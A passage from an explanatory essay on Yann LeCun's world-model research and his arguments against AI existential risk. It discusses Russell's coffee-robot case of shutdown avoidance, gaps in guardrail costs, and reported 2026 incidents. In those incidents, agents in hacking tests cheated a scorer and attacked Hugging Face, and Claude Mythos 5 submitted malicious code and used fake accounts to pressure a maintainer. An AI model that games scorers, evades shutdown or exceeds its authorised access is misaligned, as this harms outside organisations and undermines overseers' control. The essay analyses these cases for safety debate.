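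For the robot tests, the team trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and data on the arm's movements. A photograph of the desired result served as the goal. The planner sampled hundreds of possible actions, predicted the representation each would lead to, and measured its distance from the representation of the photograph. It then sampled again around the best actions, for ten rounds in all, before moving the arm.

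Both labs in which they tested the arm were absent from the training data. The comparison was with Octo, a robot model that learns to imitate demonstrations. These are the average success rates across the two labs, with ten trials per task in each:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
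| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The team also tried planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, in one of the labs. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action with 80 samples a round, and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800 samples a round, about 150 times faster per sample, and succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. This is good evidence that predicting representations takes less computation than generating video, but weaker evidence that generated video can't guide a robot, because the team had to adapt Cosmos to the job themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to use it that way.

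The planning was also much simpler than in LeCun's design. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate steps, a job that LeCun's design gives to the upper JEPA. They capped the size of each movement, but the cost function measured only the distance from the goal photograph and had no guardrail term. They also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked.

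They said they didn't plan further ahead because V-JEPA 2-AC is autoregressive. It feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors accumulate, which was also LeCun's complaint about LLMs. Looking again after every move helps a robot recover from errors, much as a proof checker helps an LLM, but it can't fix a plan that goes wrong on its tenth imagined step.

### AMI Labs and the results of 2026

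LeCun left Meta to pursue this programme at AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) describes the company's aim as developing world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details, which is almost the same as the 2022 proposal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the long-term goal is a general-purpose world model for many industries. In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models and a co-author of V-JEPA 2, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). He did not discuss product plans.

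Published research has moved faster, and several papers from that autumn address the weaknesses of V-JEPA 2. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects instead of square patches of the image. In planning tests with a simulated robot arm, it succeeded 86.1% of the time, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's model. On tasks that involved placing an object, the scores were 76.7% and zero. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 a better predictor, while keeping the same patches and goal, raised its overall score to 58.3%, so a good part of the problem was the predictor, not the idea of planning with representations.

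In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) trained the representation, the world model and a network that proposes actions together instead of in stages. Compared with earlier JEPAs, the success rate rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. Planning was also 32 times faster. But the system still failed at more than half of the long tasks, which most need a planner.

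*RoboJEPA* (2026) dropped the intermediate photographs. Its robots received one picture of the final result and had to work out all the steps themselves. Models of every size had some success on real robots, and larger ones generally did better. For comparison, π0.5, a robot model built on a vision-language model (an LLM that also takes images), had a success rate of 53% on pick-and-place but 0% on lifting an object.

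These figures come from different tests, so they can't show whether JEPAs now beat language-based robot systems in general. Language-based systems still often fail. In *RobotWorld* (2026), general-purpose AI models controlled many kinds of robot, and the best, OpenAI's Astra, completed 16 of 84 tasks. Systems with JEPA components also often fail. *JEPA-ICL* (2026), which combines these components with learning from demonstrations, succeeded 37.4% of the time across 50 two-armed tasks, up from 24.6% for VLA-JEPA, a comparable earlier system.

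Generated pictures have also been more useful for planning than the Cosmos test suggested. *World Action Planner* (2026) combines a vision-language model with a world model that generates pictures of predicted camera views. After brief further training on ten failed attempts by a real robot, the world model could generate pictures of the robot successfully placing a previously unseen can. This supports LeCun's view that robots should plan with a learned model of the world, but counts against his view that the model shouldn't generate pictures.

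## Why did LeCun dismiss existential risk, and do the arguments hold?

By episode 150, LeCun was arguing in public with Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him. In May 2023 both had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun rejected the idea that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Smith's chapter on whether AI threatens society starts at 15:38, and the one on open source at 44:47. The notes from Eye on A.I. outline only the open-source discussion, in which LeCun talked about the legal side of open-source AI and China's attitude to it, and called for a collaborative approach that reflects the needs of different countries.

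LeCun set out his case on existential risk in two TIME interviews, *Yann LeCun* in 2023 and a conversation in January 2024. He called the fears "preposterous". He said he and Hinton disagreed because Hinton thought LLMs were more intelligent than LeCun believed them to be, and was more optimistic that they could lead to human-level AI.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun thinks people imagine a superintelligent machine as an ambitious human. In his view, humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, not because they are intelligent. The cleverest people are seldom in charge. He told TIME that orangutans are clever too, but they live mostly alone and have no desire to dominate anybody. A machine would have only the goals that people gave it, and nobody would have a reason to make it want to dominate, since "nobody would buy it anyway".

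LeCun is probably right that a desire for power doesn't appear automatically once a system is clever enough. But his 2024 interviewer, Billy Perrigo, pointed out that humans are the dominant species and orangutans are not, and LeCun was wrong to brush this aside. People have destroyed much of the orangutans' forest to get timber and grow palm oil, and hardly any of them did it out of a wish to dominate orangutans.

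Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had put a more exact version of this objection to LeCun in a Facebook debate in October 2019. He described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. There is a 1% chance that someone nearby will switch it off, but the robot can disable that person first. If it leaves the person alone, it delivers the coffee with probability 0.99, and if it disables them, the probability is 1. A robot that picks the best available plan will therefore disable the person. Avoiding shutdown is then an instrumental goal, one that the robot pursues because it helps with another goal. Money, computing power and access to other people's machines help with almost any task in the same way.

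LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out a safeguard. A penalty of 0.5 for disabling a person would lower that plan's score to 0.5, below the 0.99 for leaving the person alone, so the robot would not do it. But the robot could instead lock the kitchen door or hide its off switch, and the penalty covers neither. The designers must either think of every such trick or find a general way to penalise interference with human control.

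Russell's example is also limited, because it shows that an incentive exists but not that it is strong. A real robot may never consider disabling anyone, and a 1% improvement may not be worth the effort. The incentive matters more as systems get better at finding unusual plans, so LeCun needs safeguards that keep working as that happens.

### Can designers build the safety in?

LeCun's answer is to give objective-driven systems guardrail objectives, which penalise unsafe actions. He told TIME that a system with hard-wired guardrails would be safe "by construction" because it would be unable to break them while doing a task. Someone would still have to write the guardrails, but he thought this was easier than people claimed because it resembles writing laws.

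This would be a real improvement on an LLM. Training can make harmful output from an LLM less likely, but the same network has to both do the task and avoid harmful output, and a clever prompt can sometimes get around its training. In LeCun's design, the guardrail is a separate component that users can't override with a prompt and engineers can change without retraining the rest of the system.

In May 2023 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published a critique on the forum LessWrong, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepted that the design might lead to safe and even kind machines, but only if somebody solves a hard problem that LeCun's 2022 paper leaves open, which is exactly what to put in the hard-wired cost. Nobody knows, for example, how to write "care about people" as code. Byrnes also worried that the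 part of the cost that the machine learns may differ from what the designers hard-wired.

The difficulty is worse for a JEPA than for an ordinary robot. A programmer can write a penalty for passing a hot mug over a hand if the software has a variable for the hand's position. But a JEPA learns its own representation, in which no variable is labelled "hand", let alone "person being deceived". Developers could train another network to recognise harm from examples. The penalty would then be hard-wired, but the recognition of harm would be learned and could fail in situations unlike the examples. LeCun made much the same complaint about human feedback for LLMs.

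Planning adds a further problem, because a planner searches for low costs and an undetected danger looks cheap. Suppose the guardrail catches 999 unsafe plans in every 1,000, and the planner considers 1,000 unsafe plans that would each do the task better than any safe one. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and the planner will choose a plan that got through. A better planner considers more plans, so it is more likely to find the gaps. The robot tests of V-JEPA 2 can't show whether guardrails would hold up, because they included no guardrail cost.

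The comparison with laws doesn't help LeCun much. Laws work partly because most people wouldn't commit murder anyway, and because judges can deal with cases that legislators didn't foresee. Where neither is true, as with corporate tax, people are paid to find loopholes. His phrase "by construction" is accurate only if the cost function accounts for every kind of harm that matters and the world model predicts that harm correctly, and nobody has built such a cost function or world model.

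### Would there be time to fix mistakes?

LeCun doesn't expect anyone to get all this right the first time. He associates Yudkowsky with a scenario in which a slightly flawed superintelligence escapes as soon as someone turns it on. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and filling it with a thousand passengers without testing it. Engineers made jets safe over decades of careful work that few outsiders could follow. He expects the same for AI, with each generation a little more capable and its guardrails a little better.

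TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers died while aviation reached its present level of safety. This doesn't refute LeCun's analogy between AI and aviation, since he never promised there would be no accidents. But the analogy assumes that someone will survive every AI accident to investigate it, and that AI systems won't behave better when they are being tested. Aviation also had regulators who could ground a plane.

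Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, agrees with much of LeCun's picture. In his 2022 essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he criticised Yudkowsky for underrating how much researchers can learn from experiments and failures. But he thought companies could probably build valuable AI products without first solving the problem of making AI do what people intend, so commercial failure might not force them to solve it in time. He also expected AI to go from having large effects on the world to completely transforming it in years rather than decades. Progress can be gradual, as LeCun says, and still leave much less time to fix problems than aviation engineers had.

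LeCun told TIME in 2024 that there were "millions of ways" to build bad or dangerous AI, and that the question was whether there was a way for it to go right. That is a reasonable attitude for an engineer with a single project. For the world as a whole, the companies with the most capable systems also have to use the safe design, even when a less safe one is ready sooner.

### Is closed AI the greater danger?

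LeCun worries far more about who controls AI. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that concentrated power over proprietary systems was a bigger danger than everything else. He expects AI assistants to replace search engines and to supply most of what people read and hear. If a few companies in the United States and China own them all, those companies will influence what billions of people know and believe. No assistant is free of bias, so he thinks people need a wide choice of assistants for the same reason they need a wide choice of newspapers.

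Few countries can afford to build a leading model, so LeCun wants developers to publish model weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Anybody can then run the model and adapt it to their own language and values. He has since gone further with Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world would train one open model while keeping their data local and exchanging only weights. In a United Nations speech transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that the dangers of AI in cyberattacks and bioweapons were "very widely overstated", and compared limits on access to restricting the printing press in the 15th century.

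The worry about concentrated power is a good one, and people who fear extinction often share it. But if somebody finds a dangerous use for a closed model, its owner can block that use or switch the model off, as OpenAI said it did with the main model behind the Hugging Face attack described below. A developer can't recall an open model's published weights, and anyone who has a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

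In 2024 LeCun answered that there was little to recall. He cited a study by the research institute RAND, which found that the LLMs of the time didn't make it easier to plan a biological attack. He then conceded to TIME that "future systems are a different story". For those, he proposed making the technology as open as possible, so that progress is fast and criminals always trail behind. If they did attack, he said, it would be "my good AI against your bad AI".

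It isn't clear why the criminals would lag behind, since they can download the same weights as everyone else. Defenders may have more computers and more people, and in software that could be enough, because the AI that finds a flaw can also help fix it. Those advantages are less reassuring in biology, where a new disease can spread faster than anyone can make and distribute a vaccine. When Perrigo objected that police and armies rely on a monopoly of force, LeCun replied that anyone in the United States can buy a gun. Perrigo asked whether that was going well, and LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. That may have been true, but it weakens his use of gun ownership to defend giving everyone access to powerful AI.

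Some of LeCun's aims don't require publishing the most capable models. A country could build a good assistant in its own language from an open model a year or two behind the best. He would probably object that people will use the best system available, as he said in his UN speech. If he is right, the gap between open and closed models matters for democracy as well as for safety, and there may be no policy that is good for both.

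### The attacks of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (LLMs that take actions with software tools) attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had asked them to break into practice targets.

OpenAI's agents caused the largest incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board they had set up without permission to help each other cheat in the test, and that 700 joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was that they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

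The other case occurred while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders in nine of 43 runs.

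This evidence gives some support to both sides of the dominance argument. Nothing in Greenblatt's summary suggests that the agents sought power for its own sake, and they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer, so LeCun was right on that point. But they were pursuing a good score, and breaking into another company's systems looked like a way to get one. This is the problem Russell illustrated with his coffee robot, and here it is hard to dismiss as a thought experiment. It is still a long way from extinction, and the agents' task had primed them to consider hacking from the start.

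*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun had "zero concerns" about the incidents. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep agents away from the outside world. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

The sandbox explanation fits some cases well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents in which Claude models got into real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The explanation fits the AISI case less well, because AISI had left internet access on deliberately, as was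 then its standard practice. Better containment would still have prevented the attack, and AISI has tightened its own. But people want agents that can send email and work on shared software, and those agents need access to systems outside the sandbox.

LeCun's other explanation, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do," is true only in a very literal sense. People had asked them to pass a test, and they were trying to pass it. But a teacher who tells a student to pass an exam hasn't asked the student to break into the examiner's office. Russell and Byrnes were worried about this gap between the goal people state and the conduct they would accept, so LeCun's explanation mostly describes the problem and does little to answer it.

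The incidents also test LeCun's belief that people will correct mistakes as they go. Some organizations have done so. AISI no longer leaves the internet on by default, and Anthropic went looking for incidents that nobody had noticed. OpenAI's record is worse. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. Marcus agrees with LeCun that the agents did what they were programmed to do, and he blames management too. But if managers ignore warnings when a release date is close, LeCun's argument is weaker, because it relies on them to fix problems in time.

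### Would LeCun's own design have behaved better?

In May 2026 LeCun argued that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe" and complained that they can't predict the consequences of their actions, according to the show notes of Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). This is consistent with his campaign to give everyone open LLMs only if LLMs are too limited to do great damage. He did tell the UN that they "are not very smart" outside coding and mathematics, but coding is the skill that hackers need.

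AISI's follow-up experiments suggest that his diagnosis is incomplete. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. So it could predict the harm, at least when asked, but this didn't prevent the attacks. They found similar results in models from other companies.

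An objective-driven system might do better here, since it has to score the predicted outcome of every plan against its objectives and compare the results before it acts. A prediction of harm would automatically count against a plan, whereas an LLM can make the same prediction and still go ahead. This is the best evidence for LeCun's design from the incidents.

But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. A guardrail cost might not have caught this mistake. Suppose harming a person costs 100, and the world model assigns a probability of one in a thousand that the person is real. The expected cost is then 0.1, so the attack goes ahead if it improves the task score by more than that. LeCun could reply that his world model would learn only to predict accurately, with no reward for convenient conclusions,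 so it would be less prone to this kind of error than an LLM that has learned to pass tests. That seems plausible to the extent that designers can keep training for prediction separate from training for reward, but a planner powerful enough to do the job would still be searching for whatever errors remained.
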